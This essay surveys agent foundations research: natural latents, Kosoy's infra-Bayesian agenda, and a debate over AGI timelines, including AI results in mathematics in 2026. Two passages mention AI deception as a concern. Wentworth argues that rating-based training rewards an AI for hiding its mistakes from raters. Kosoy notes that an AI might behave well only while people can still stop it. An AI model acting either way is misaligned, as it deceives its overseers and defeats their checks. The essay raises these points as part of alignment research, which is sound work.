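Wentworth and Lorell thought natural latents had removed the main theoretical obstacle. Earlier versions of the mathematics had required infinite systems and worked poorly with approximation. So in late 2023 they tried to "speedrun" the theory-practice gap by building a product. Wentworth had already suggested testing his hypotheses through products in a grant application, which he discussed with its evaluator in *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*. Users' reactions would show whether the theory worked and guide improvements.

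The product was an image editor. The two researchers took a standard image-generating network and looked inside it for natural latents that users would be able to change. If natural latents matched human concepts better than the variables other people had used, an edit would feel like changing a thing in the picture. Wentworth wanted to be able to move one person's head, for example, not just move some part of the image in a natural-looking way.

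To save time, they tried the easiest and crudest method at every step. They knew that this would probably fail, but expected to learn from the failure. After three to four months, the editor did not work very well. Wentworth said that the results were about as good as those of his earlier experiment with a small network trained on handwritten digits, but that he had set a much higher standard this time.

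Wentworth and Lorell came to regard the project as "a pretty major mistake", mainly because they learned so little from its failure. The crude methods probably contributed to this, since a hurried implementation can fail for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it. The failure therefore doesn't refute natural latents, but it does count against Wentworth's claim that partial theory can quickly become useful in an emergency. If AGI is close, he proposes to do much the same thing, putting something together in a few months from the best available understanding. This was only one attempt, though, and image editing is a different task from aligning an AI.

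They spent several more weeks applying the theory to fluid mechanics, hoping for a much better fluid simulator, and had nothing notable to report by the end of 2024. By then they had started another project with an image generator. When a reader quoted Wentworth's 2022 warning back to him, he answered that crossing the gap had been about as hard as he expected. He was more worried about the opposite mistake, in which researchers study current networks so closely that their findings don't apply to future ones.

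### Lower odds and a split forecast

In December 2024 Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome at "definitely below 50%". He had earlier been optimistic because he hoped the field would soon agree on a paradigm (a shared set of questions and tools) and then speed up. He had largely given up that hope, and now assumed that he and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves.

Earlier that year the two had estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. Wentworth thought this was possible because he believed working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. Still, the estimate was a large change from 2022, when he had expected to finish in seven years. If he was assuming AGI in about ten years, it implied 30 to 40 years of work at the current pace. Part of the difference may come from losing the help he had expected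 from other researchers.

Wentworth's timelines now depended on whether reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, would lead to "criticality", the point at which AI can improve itself without human help and in more than narrow ways. He guessed that they would not and that the excitement was overblown. In that case, he thought AGI would need another breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and was probably about ten years away. An AI winter, a collapse of interest and investment, would be likely within a year or so. If the excitement was justified, he thought criticality was two to three years away, and any good outcome would probably require people to hand much of alignment research to AI.

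### The limits of outsourcing research to AI

In the 2025 update, Wentworth wrote that he and Lorell would mostly stay with foundations "until very late in the game", whether AGI is two years away or ten. If it is ten years away, there is time to develop the theory. If it is two, people will need AI to do some of the research, and he expects people's understanding of the problem to be the limit, because they have to tell real progress from "slop".

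He had argued for this at greater length in the 2023 plan, using a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green or transparent ink. A better expert would hardly help, because the client doesn't understand the subject well enough to ask for something possible. Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI to solve alignment are in the client's position. He also thinks common training methods make things worse, because an AI rewarded based on human ratings is also rewarded for hiding its mistakes from the raters.

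Soares and Fallenstein made a similar point in 2014, arguing that delegation requires a clear statement of the task. The argument is stronger for definitions than for proofs. Software can check a mathematical proof regardless of why anyone wanted it, so an AI's proofs need not be hard to trust. But a proof checker could not determine whether an AI had chosen the right definitions. The translation theorem for natural latents, for example, has a short proof, and the difficult part was finding two conditions that capture something about concepts. Wentworth considers ad hoc definitions the main way inexperienced theorists go wrong.

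However, his evidence is an analogy, and he gives no measurement of how much a person's understanding improves the research they get from an AI. It also doesn't follow that natural abstraction is what people most need to understand. Someone who accepted everything he says about outsourcing might instead study how to evaluate AI research directly.

The argument also explains why new forecasts have so little effect on his plans. He recommends nearly the same work whether AGI is two years away or ten. Evidence that his kind of understanding doesn't help people supervise AI research could do more to change his mind.

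### How his forecasts turned out

Wentworth's forecast about the field was the most important of these, and it has not come true. In 2021 he expected alignment research to acquire a paradigm in about five years, and called this a crucial part of his optimism. Those five years end this month. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full time on natural abstractions. Wentworth had allowed that he might have a workable paradigm that nobody else adopted, but in December 2025 he described the search for the next major step as "wide open", so he had not met that weaker standard either. His 40% forecast of faster convergence is weaker evidence about his judgement, since he thought faster convergence probably wouldn't happen.

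The three years Wentworth had privately allowed for the core concepts ended at the close of 2024. By then he had natural latents, which he considers perhaps the only rigorous result so far on the central problem. They identify which information has to pass between distant parts of a system, but not how a mind should represent that information or what laws connect the resulting variables, as a gas law connects pressure and temperature. He understands even less about how a network comes to represent the structure of its environment. The deadline was never exact, because he had expected theory and practice to overlap, but the concepts are clearly unfinished.

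The AI winter did not come. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) reports that the technology "leapt forward" in 2025 and valuations rose even faster, though its writers thought a financial crash highly likely. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, people became sceptical of short timelines during 2025, but in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting that AI would soon accelerate its own development.

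Wentworth had predicted a winter only if the excitement about reasoning models was overblown. The absence of a winter is therefore some evidence that the excitement was justified, and that his shorter timeline is right. In that timeline, criticality arrives between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's November forecast also puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If the shorter timeline is right, his threshold of 18 to 24 months before criticality had passed by the middle of 2026 at the latest. By the rule he set in 2021, he should then already be turning whatever theory he has into a usable method.

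Wentworth doesn't say in the 2025 update whether he thinks this, and he gives no new probability of success or timeline. A reader asked how his timelines had changed and suggested that criticality might be about five years away, which would fall between his two scenarios.

### Criticism and the work in 2026

Critics have questioned the pace and direction of this research since at least March 2023, when Jenner, Lang and Chan wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results in *Natural Abstractions* and criticised the agenda's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

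A commenter on the 2025 update made the complaint more bluntly. Wentworth had said that he needed to be three to four times as productive, and the commenter saw no sign that he was close to on track. The commenter blamed Wentworth's habit of jumping from a few examples to a general theory, which Francis Bacon had criticised in the followers of Aristotle. The commenter thought the resulting theory was likely to be too simple and "probably basically useless", but admitted to not having followed the research closely since the summer of 2024, and asked for any evidence that it would help people give an AI the right goals.

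A second reader agreed, and guessed that at least 10,000 people had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts. The first commenter thought that figure far too high and ranked Wentworth third among thinkers on the philosophy of alignment, behind Yudkowsky and Douglas Hofstadter. The second reader was willing to lower the figure to perhaps 1,000, and placed him in the top ten for understanding of alignment. Neither critic doubted his ability, but both doubted that concepts have a single compact theory that two people could find in time. Wentworth seems not to have replied to either.

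Wentworth's current plan is to find a suitable goal among an AI's own concepts and make the AI pursue it. The first commenter also objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI with a different kind of mind might not form them. This would matter even if the theory succeeded. The gas example doesn't answer the objection, because it leaves out the observer's mind.

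People sympathetic to the work have found a related weakness. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), by someone learning the theory, points out that Wentworth and Lorell repeatedly discuss gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, but very rarely friendship or goodness. It also criticizes them for too much hand-waving in connecting the mathematics to their examples. It proposes working carefully through a fixed set of test cases that ranges from a particular ball and an enclosed gas to monogamy and consciousness, starting with the most physical. This is close to the gradual method that the critic of the 2025 update recommended.

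The work gained another full-time researcher in January 2026, when a former manager of MIRI's communications team began studying natural abstractions with Wentworth. The newcomer found that a few hours of Wentworth's explanations provided about a week's worth of material. Much of what Wentworth knew had never been properly written down, so one of the newcomer's first tasks was to write it up. Wentworth had not published a plan for 2026 by 5 December, but his last three updates all came out in the final days of the year.

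## Vanessa Kosoy continues the learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy has kept working on agent foundations without adapting her research to short timelines. She was an algorithm engineer for many years, mostly in computer vision, before she moved into AI safety in the mid-2010s, and MIRI funded part of her research. She did not join MIRI's shift to outreach because she thought there was more time than its leaders believed, and that mathematics was the best use of that time.

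Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a programme to build a theory of agents out of learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much data and computation an algorithm needs to perform well. She first described the programme in 2018 and gave a fuller account in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023).

### What AIXI lacks

Kosoy starts from AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that considers every computable world, and the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by acting and receiving rewards. She asks what these lack as accounts of real agents and tries to supply it.

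The most obvious gap is computation, since no computer could run AIXI. Theorists have efficient learning algorithms for worlds with few possible states, but those worlds are far simpler than the real one, and the algorithms only work if every mistake is reversible.

Another gap is the lack of guarantees. AIXI does as well as possible on average over all the worlds it considers, but an agent acts in only one of them. Kosoy wants to prove that an agent will learn to act well in whichever world it occupies, and to calculate how much data it will need. Suppose that in one world pressing the left button brings permanent reward and pressing the right one brings permanent failure, while in another world the buttons are reversed. No agent can be sure of doing well in both, because its first press is final. Or suppose an agent has to enter a password of 20 binary digits and learns only at the end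 whether it was right. This world is very simple to describe, but the agent may have to try about a million passwords. Kosoy thinks both problems come from how theorists usually define a guarantee, and that they need a better definition.

AIXI also cares only about its own observations, while a person can care about how many people have malaria. It looks for simple descriptions of what it observes. Physicists instead look for simple equations about particles and fields, which would be much more complicated as predictions about the light reaching a retina. And because AIXI is an ideal, it gives no way to tell which real systems are agents or what they want.

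Kosoy hopes that filling these gaps will let people prove that an AI design is aligned, given clearly stated assumptions, much as cryptographers prove that a system is secure. She has a candidate design, Physicalist Superimitation, though it is still much too vague for anyone to build. The AI would treat a human as one of the computations that the universe is running. It would work out which computations are agents, use cause and effect to identify its user among them, and infer the user's values from both their thinking and their behaviour. Each of these steps needs theory that AIXI doesn't provide.

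### Hypotheses that leave things out

The best-developed part of the agenda deals with nonrealizability, where none of an agent's hypotheses is true. Emmy faces this problem in *Embedded Agency*. It is especially hard to avoid when the world contains other agents. For example, if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, the simulation never ends.

Kosoy told Filan (2021) that she and Alex Appel created infra-Bayesianism to solve this problem in reinforcement learning. They had presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a definite probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions, with no view about which of them is correct. The agent can therefore describe the parts of the world it understands and leave the rest open. It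 then chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

max over π of [ min over μ in C of E(U | μ, π) ]

Here C is the set of distributions, μ is any one of them, and E(U | μ, π) is the expected reward from following π if μ is true.

Suppose a trader divides its money each day between two assets. Asset A pays 10 if the market rises and nothing if it falls. Asset B pays 4 if the market rises and 6 if it falls. If the chance of a rise is p, the average payment is 10p from A and 6 − 2p from B, so A is better when p is above 50%. A rival that can predict the trader's choices sets p each day to any value between 30% and 80%.

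The first trader is Bayesian, and in all its hypotheses p never changes. It estimates p from past days and puts everything into the asset that looks better. Whenever the estimate is above 50%, the rival sets p at 30%, and A pays only 3 on average. Whenever the estimate is below 50%, the rival sets p at 80%, and B pays 4.4. The estimate ends up near 50%, with three days at 30% for every two at 80%, and the trader earns about 3.6 a day. More data won't help, because none of its hypotheses includes a rival.

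An infra-Bayesian trader can adopt the hypothesis that p is somewhere between 30% and 80% each day, for reasons it doesn't understand. Its worst case is 3 if it puts everything into A and 4.4 if it puts everything into B. But it can do better by putting one sixth of its money into A and the rest into B:

(1/6)(10p) + (5/6)(6 − 2p) = 5

The p cancels out, so the trader earns 5 a day on average whatever the rival does. Every other split has a lower worst-case average.

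The agent can also hold several of these incomplete hypotheses and learn which to rely on. Suppose the trader considers a second one, that p never falls below 60%. If that is true, putting everything into A earns at least 6. The trader gives each hypothesis a weight and scores each option by the weighted sum of its worst-case earnings. If the second hypothesis has weight w, putting everything into A scores 6w + 3(1 − w), while the cautious split still scores 5. The trader should move everything into A once w is above two thirds.

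This protection can reduce the trader's earnings. If p were always 80%, the cautious trader would earn 5 a day when it could have earned 8. The guarantee also fails if the truth lies outside every set. A trader convinced that p never falls below 60% will earn only 3 on a day when p is 30%. So an infra-Bayesian agent still needs assumptions, but they can be much weaker. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* explains that the full theory uses infradistributions, which are more general than sets of probabilities.

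Kosoy came to the theory partly through puzzles such as Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000 and another holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. A predictor has put $1 million in the second box only if it foresaw that you would leave the first. Whatever the boxes contain, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the second, yet people who take only the second leave much richer. Kosoy treats this as a case of nonrealizability, because an agent cannot simulate a predictor that is simulating the agent. She has shown that infra-Bayesian agents behave optimally in problems of this kind.

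Other researchers have begun to turn the theory into working programs. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal and colleagues (2026) built an agent that keeps a collection of incomplete hypotheses, updates them and picks the action with the best worst case. They tested it in an environment where some of the uncertainty had no probabilities attached, and measured regret, the gap between the reward an agent receives and the reward the best policy would have received. Their agent had lower worst-case regret than standard reinforcement learners, and it also chose correctly in Newcomb's problem. These problems suit infra-Bayesianism, and worst-case regret is the measure it is meant to improve. The experiment is good evidence that people can implement the theory, but gives little indication of how it would perform at the scale of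 modern AI.

### What the time is for

In an interview with Will Petillo between November 2023 and May 2024, Kosoy explained why she continues the learning-theoretic agenda. Two of her arguments are easy to confuse because both concern time.

One reason to continue the agenda depends on long timelines. Kosoy thought it "a little extreme" to expect AGI within ten years, and believed that AI capable of threatening human survival was several decades away. She agreed with her colleagues at MIRI that AI companies were heading for disaster, and was less pessimistic than they were only because she thought more time remained. If she was right about the timeline, even slow research had a reasonable chance of finishing in time.

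The other argument applies even if AI is advancing quickly. If governments manage to delay dangerous AI, Kosoy asks, "buying us time for what?" A delay doesn't solve the alignment problem, so somebody has to use it to find a solution, and she thinks foundational theory is the most important thing to work on. On this view, shorter timelines make theorists more dependent on a delay, but their work is no less useful if one comes.

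She told Petillo that theory is the key "in any world", but neither argument can establish that. If AGI is three years away and nobody delays it, a theory that needs decades won't be finished in time. Partial results might still help, but she would need a separate argument for that, like the one Wentworth makes.

The second argument also works only if theory is a better use of the extra time than experiments. Kosoy thinks it is, mainly because the trends found in experiments on today's AI can break without warning when systems become more capable or developers switch to a new design. Without a theory, nobody knows how far to trust a trend. She compares AI with climate science, where physicists know why carbon dioxide warms the planet and so can predict a climate that nobody has yet observed. If they had only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, people could argue forever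 about its cause, and she thinks AI researchers are in that position.

Developers could learn from their mistakes instead, and Kosoy expects them to fix problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions) well enough to sell their products. But this works only if people survive each mistake, and she worries about mistakes that would kill everyone. She still wants theorists and experimenters to work closely together, but thinks extra effort should go into theory because it has fallen behind.

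### The conservative metastrategy

Kosoy's *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, posted on 31 December 2023, compares her own approach with three others. It distinguishes an alignment strategy, which is a way to solve the technical problem, such as having an AI learn human values or delegating the research to AI, from a metastrategy, which is a way for people to arrive at a solution in time.

She favours what she calls the conservative metastrategy. People would first stop as much other work on AI capabilities as they can. They would then develop the theory of agents until they could propose an alignment method with high confidence. If possible, they would leave until last any results that would help someone build more powerful AI. Next they would test the theory in experiments designed to do little harm if it is wrong, and return to the mathematics if a test failed. The tests would gradually become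 more ambitious until people were ready to deploy an AI that could defend humanity against dangerous ones.

AI companies say they follow a different approach, which Kosoy calls incrementalist. They make an AI more capable, align it, check that the alignment worked, and repeat. She thinks the checking is the weakest part. An AI might behave well only because it knows people can still stop it, and nobody has tools that reliably reveal such a motive. A sudden advance could also make previous alignment methods useless. While the company looked for new ones, the advance might leak to less careful developers. Theory can leak too, but Kosoy thinks this is less dangerous because turning a theorem into a working system usually takes further steps.

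The third approach, which she calls Butlerian, is to postpone transformative AI indefinitely. Humanity would give up the technology's enormous benefits and would still need a way, without help from advanced AI, to stop everyone from building it. Kosoy thinks this is probably much harder than solving alignment.

The fourth, transhumanist approach is Yudkowsky's proposal to halt AI, make people more intelligent and have them solve alignment. It competes most directly with Kosoy's plan, because both begin with a halt but differ in what people would do during it. Kosoy thinks that greatly increasing the intelligence of adults is harder than aligning AI, and that genetic methods would take too long. Changes to the brain might also alter people's values in ways that are hard to detect, and the necessary experiments are probably illegal in most countries. She still thinks people could pursue both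 plans at once, since enhancing humans doesn't make AI more capable.

Kosoy believes a competent civilisation would choose the conservative approach, though she accepts that this doesn't prove it is best for ours. One commenter objected that taking more time and relying on mathematics are separate ideas, which she had combined. Someone could support a long halt but want to spend it on machine learning and psychology, which use mathematics but rarely depend on rigorous proofs. The commenter doubted that anyone could "math all the way from atoms to human values" in a form that engineers could use, and saw the preference for mathematics as little more than taste.

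This objection directly challenges Kosoy's claim about the time a halt would provide. In a footnote to her post, she answers critics who doubt that her theory is possible by arguing that a competent civilisation would make a serious attempt at it before trying anything else. That is a good reason for some people to try, particularly when so few are doing so, but a weaker reason to make theory the main use of a halt. To justify that priority, Kosoy has to rely on her argument that experiments alone cannot show how future systems will behave.

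### Theory and deep learning

Nearly all leading AI systems are deep neural networks, so Kosoy's choice of subject looks strange. She accepts that learning is central to intelligence, and sees the success of deep learning as strong evidence for this. But nobody has a satisfactory mathematical explanation of why deep learning works. Theorists have proved that training a network can be hopelessly slow on some problems, even when the network can represent the right answer. Yet in practice, training often succeeds on text, sound and images. The real world must therefore have some general property that makes it learnable. Kosoy suspects that this property has to do with the world being made of parts that can be understood separately, but nobody has worked out the details.

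Another reason she works more generally is that future AGI might use different algorithms. Her theory also has to cover humans, because she wants to use it to design an AI that learns what people value. And she thinks we can't settle what it means for an agent to be aligned by studying a particular algorithm.

Kosoy described three ways her theory could eventually affect real systems. Somebody might develop a good theory of deep learning, which researchers could combine with hers to prove things about neural networks. Her theory might lead to new learning algorithms that replace deep learning. Or engineers might copy the structure of a simple algorithm that theorists understand. They did this with deep Q-learning, which is based on an older method called Q-learning and uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action.

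Of these routes, a replacement for deep learning seems the least likely to be ready soon, because it would have to compete with methods that companies have spent years and vast sums improving. Copying a simple algorithm could be much quicker, but a proof about the simple version would not carry over to the complicated one. The first route offers guarantees about the kind of system people actually build, but it depends on a theory of deep learning that does not yet exist.

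Kosoy has since started work that might help provide one. She leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) and lists its three main subjects in an appeal for funding, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*. The first is a theory of how algorithms can learn much faster by exploiting the fact that the world is made of parts. She writes that this theory may either explain how deep learning generalises or lead to competitive algorithms with strong guarantees. The other two subjects are agents that reason about their own thinking and worlds that contain several agents.

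### Whether it can finish in time

Kosoy acknowledged in April 2023 that the work might come too late. She was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but found it much harder to say whether it would do so in time. Most of the work remained to be done. Progress had been good for the hours people had put in, and she had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole project.

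Kosoy's answer was to recruit more people. Soares had argued that adding researchers to an alignment programme doesn't help much. Kosoy replied that her programme contained many well-defined problems that people could work on at the same time. If so, the serial-time argument applies less to her agenda than to most theoretical work, although some of her problems may still depend on solutions to others.

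Recruitment has been slow. Kosoy's later appeal for funding describes a team of two, herself and Appel, who wanted to hire a third researcher. It raised nothing on the site where she posted it, though CORAL had spent about $400,000 from other sources over the previous year. Shallow Review lists only six papers under the agenda. The research has an audience outside AI safety. Kosoy is doing a PhD at the Technion, an Israeli university, and the *Conference Program* of COLT 2026, a leading conference on learning theory, lists her paper *Ambiguous Online Learning*. That is a good sign for the mathematics, but interest from learning theorists doesn't show that the work helps align AI.

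Kosoy made her forecast to Petillo at least two and a half years ago. She said that language models mainly imitated people and were not strongly superhuman, except in the breadth of their knowledge. She agreed with Petillo that developers would eventually add something more powerful, perhaps reinforcement learning. They did so within about a year, with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Her forecast of "multiple decades" still fits the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast for AGI, but not the AI Futures Project's.

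If the AI Futures Project is right, the first of Kosoy's two arguments fails and her case depends on the second, which requires a long halt. The conservative metastrategy begins with such a halt, and she names unsafe AI arriving first as the main way it could fail. ALTER (2026), the Israeli non-profit through which she receives her salary, reported in the middle of the year that CORAL was making progress and had funding until about the end of 2027.

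## Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen disagree about timelines

Kosoy's hope that slow theory has time to finish depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who both worked on agent foundations at MIRI, disagree about this. In 2025 Demski thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would be improving itself without limit by 2029. Benson-Tilsen put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at around 1%, or perhaps 0.5%.

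Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued about timelines in a video call and then in writing, and published the written exchange in July 2025 as *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Benson-Tilsen thinks people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. Demski had noticed that his forecast depended on whom he had talked to last. His median forecast for the arrival of superintelligence was decades away after a conversation with Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years after one with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. He wanted to see whether he could defend a view of his own.

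### Benson-Tilsen's forecast

Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within about 10 to 15 years and a further 40–45% chance of arriving in the 45 years after that. His median was about 2075. He presented these numbers as rough guesses, and said the first would be lower if he had not allowed for his model being wrong.

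Benson-Tilsen used "AGI" to mean AI that changes the world in the way humanity has, by figuring out how to figure things out and then using what it learns to build powerful things. He thinks people will get there by combining several major ideas about intelligence, on the scale of gradient descent or universal computation. In his view, such ideas come from a few exceptional thinkers, and one often depends on another that has to be found first. This is Soares's argument about serial time, applied to building AGI instead of aligning it. If Benson-Tilsen is right, AGI is held back by the same slow progress as agent foundations, and theorists have more time than most forecasts imply.

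In a later comment on the post, he wrote that he still basically thought all of it, and in 2025 he cited the post to support his much lower figure for 2030.

### How the exchange went

Benson-Tilsen began by asking why people with short timelines expect current research to soon produce AI that can solve truly new problems. They point out that AI can do more tasks every year, though some grant that it does much worse on problems of that kind. In his view, a strong mind needs many ideas about how to learn and think. Evolution found them through an enormous search that tested each design over a whole lifetime. People have found few of them, and he considers success on familiar tasks weak evidence that today's systems contain the rest.

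He thinks language models lack the ability to form a concept instead of copying it. Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is, and attach the word afterwards. Other people already have the concept, but the child still has to form it. Language models, he argued, mostly take their concepts from human text.

Demski first argued from a trend. GPT-1, in 2018, wrote roughly like a primary-school pupil, and GPT-4, in 2023, wrote like an undergraduate in every subject. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, because humans wrote the training data. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

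He then discussed how AI companies had changed their training methods, each of which has its own ceiling. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people can write in large quantities. In late 2022, ChatGPT added training on human ratings, which raised the ceiling to what people can recognise as a good answer. The reasoning models of 2024 added training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Such a model tries many lines of reasoning and learns from those that succeed, so its ceiling is whatever people can test, which includes performance far above their own. Companies had made two such changes in four years, and Demski expected them to find other methods when the present ones reached their ceilings.

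He borrowed another step in his argument from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research. He argued that AI doesn't have to improve at everything, because if it becomes good enough at programming and running experiments, it will speed up the research that removes its other weaknesses.

Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would help much. He thought that giving researchers ten times as much free time would not produce the missing ideas ten times as fast, because most people never have such an idea. He also thought the companies were not looking for these ideas, so their speed hardly mattered. He put the chance that the companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4%.

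Demski thought this was the wrong picture of research. In his experience, patient work can often make an algorithm ten or a hundred times faster without any stroke of genius. He also thought a shortage of labour had held back AI research. Generations of graduate students might take 30 years to carry out a professor's vision, and AI could reduce that to weeks. Researchers could then try all the neglected ideas and quickly learn which ones worked.

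Mateusz Bagiński, who attended the call, compared Demski's optimism to a mistake that safety researchers often criticise. They warn that fixing dangers one at a time will fail because an unforeseen danger will eventually appear. Bagiński argued that someone fixing AI's weaknesses one at a time should likewise expect unforeseen weaknesses. Demski replied that a safety researcher facing a superintelligence may not survive the first mistake, while a capabilities researcher can fail and try again.

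This is a good answer, and it should worry theorists, because it means people may be able to build AGI by trial and error before anyone has the concepts needed to align it, even if both tasks are equally hard in principle. But Bagiński later pointed out that unlimited retries guarantee success only with unlimited time, and Demski had forecast success by 2030.

The two also disagreed about specific experiments. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on about as much language as a person learns from, and some of these models have matched GPT-2. Demski concluded that language models' usual need for much more data was not a basic limitation, since the researchers had achieved this on small budgets. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 was much worse than current models. In another experiment, a model that had seen only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes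 write the function's code. Demski saw a little creativity in this, while Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a label to something it already had. They never agreed on what would count as creativity, and Demski worried that people would keep redefining it as whatever AI could not yet do.

They came closer to the source of their disagreement when Benson-Tilsen pointed out that mathematicians publish a proof but not the failed attempts behind it, or the habits of mind that told them which attempts to drop. A model trained on their papers therefore learns only from the finished proofs. Demski agreed that much depended on whether near-future models could represent the important parts of thinking, and whether their training would teach them those parts. He expected that more of the same research would be enough.

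### Why Demski lowered his estimate

Demski's forecast for the arrival of superintelligence was concentrated before 2030. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing about 3.5-fold a year, and he doubted that investors could fund that growth for much longer. If superintelligence had not arrived by 2030, he expected progress to slow, and he would have more reason to doubt deep learning. Benson-Tilsen didn't see why the probability should drop so suddenly. He thought any missing idea might take somewhat longer than expected, which should spread the probability over decades.

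Demski gave superintelligence by mid-2030 at most a 10% chance if training runs grew larger but nothing else changed. Most of his original 50% estimate therefore depended on new methods, whose arrival is much harder to forecast than growth in computing power.

When he went through the next few years in detail, he saw two ways an intelligence explosion could begin before 2030. Either one or two more changes in training methods would have to be enough to produce AI capable of major innovation, or scaling alone would have to do it before the money ran out around 2028. He was unsure that either was plausible, and lowered his estimate to about 30%.

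Benson-Tilsen still saw no justification for 30%. He argued that to predict someone will finish the first bridge within a few years, you need to know what a bridge requires and how much of that people have worked out. He thought Demski had shown only that people were trying to build one.

Demski's estimate fell from 50% to 30% without any new event in the outside world. That is to his credit as a debater, but a researcher shouldn't base a career on that difference. Benson-Tilsen's figure is steadier, but he admits he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires, which is hard to reconcile with a figure as low as 1%.

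### AI's mathematical results in 2026

Demski had supplied some of the best evidence against his own forecast. Language models were as good as an interactive textbook at explaining category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but they made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, he typically got a plausible argument with a logical error, usually a step that assumed the conclusion. Newer models still made these errors, but the errors were harder to spot.

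This evidence was soon out of date. In February 2026 the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to answer ten research-level questions with AI. Mathematicians had chosen the questions because they were unlikely to be in the training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. Also in February, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* still described the long-standing problems that AI had helped solve as minor.

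By 1 August an unreleased OpenAI model, Astra, had solved ten problems on which nobody had improved the main result for at least a decade. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimate that the solutions took roughly $2,000 worth of computation at its usual prices. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) took this to be the cost per problem, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

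These results overturn Demski's observation that models fail at new proofs, but they support his explanation of it. He had thought better training could fix the failures, and that AI could exceed human ability wherever people could test its answers. The results also make it much harder to maintain a view that was still common among experts early in the year. The mathematician Daniel Litt, interviewed for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, said that models had not really solved problems that needed creativity.

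Demski had said he could imagine a world by mid-2027 in which AI mostly "just works" for programming and mathematics without being very creative. From there, he gave people a 30% chance of building strongly superhuman AI within a few more years. AI seems to have reached that level early in mathematics, which makes his starting point more credible, but we can't tell from this whether 30% was the right figure.

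### What would change Benson-Tilsen's mind

When pressed for predictions, Benson-Tilsen said that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't come up by themselves with many mathematical concepts as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time after training on 1/300 as much data. He had not predicted that AI would fail to prove new theorems.

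The mathematical results have no bearing on the third prediction. Whether they refute the first depends on what kind of work they required. Benson-Tilsen calls part of mathematics "algebraic", meaning that the right concepts already exist and only need to be manipulated. He expects AI to do well at this. Around the start of 2026, a reader commenting on the exchange asked whether AI's solutions to some of Paul Erdős's open problems had changed his mind. "Very little / hard to evaluate," he answered. He would be surprised if mathematicians began to take many concepts from models' reasoning and use them in further theory.

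Something close to this has since happened at least once. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed a problem about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. GPT-5.4 Pro solved it. Mathematicians had, since 1935, started on such questions by translating them from analysis into probability. The model stayed with analysis and used the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying prime numbers. Jared Lichtman, who had worked on the problem for years, compared the proof to a chess opening that players had overlooked out of convention. He, Terence Tao and others then developed the method, with further help from AI, and used it to settle other conjectures.

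Mathematicians had therefore taken an idea from a model and built theory on it. But the model had combined known tools, and Benson-Tilsen had asked for many new concepts. He had already discounted a new algorithm in 2025, when a reader commenting on the exchange brought up Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which had found a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, and the system keeps or discards each version based on automatic tests. Benson-Tilsen expected AI to make many such gains in "algebraic" areas, and thought they were little evidence about whether AGI was near.

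AI's solutions to long-open problems are harder for Benson-Tilsen to explain. Either the problems needed fewer new concepts than mathematicians believed, or AI can supply some of those concepts. He could choose the first explanation. He has argued that when a machine does something impressive, people should partly raise their estimate of its intelligence and partly lower their estimate of the intelligence the task needs. Choosing the first explanation is sensible for any single result, but someone who chose it every time could never learn that machines had become creative.

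A reader of the 2023 post suggested a test that avoids this problem. Developers would train an AI without any human mathematics and see whether it could solve more than 95% of the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The AI would have to invent the necessary concepts instead of finding them in its training data. Benson-Tilsen agreed that success would be "really crazy to see". The test doesn't apply to language models trained on the mathematical literature, however many open problems they solve.

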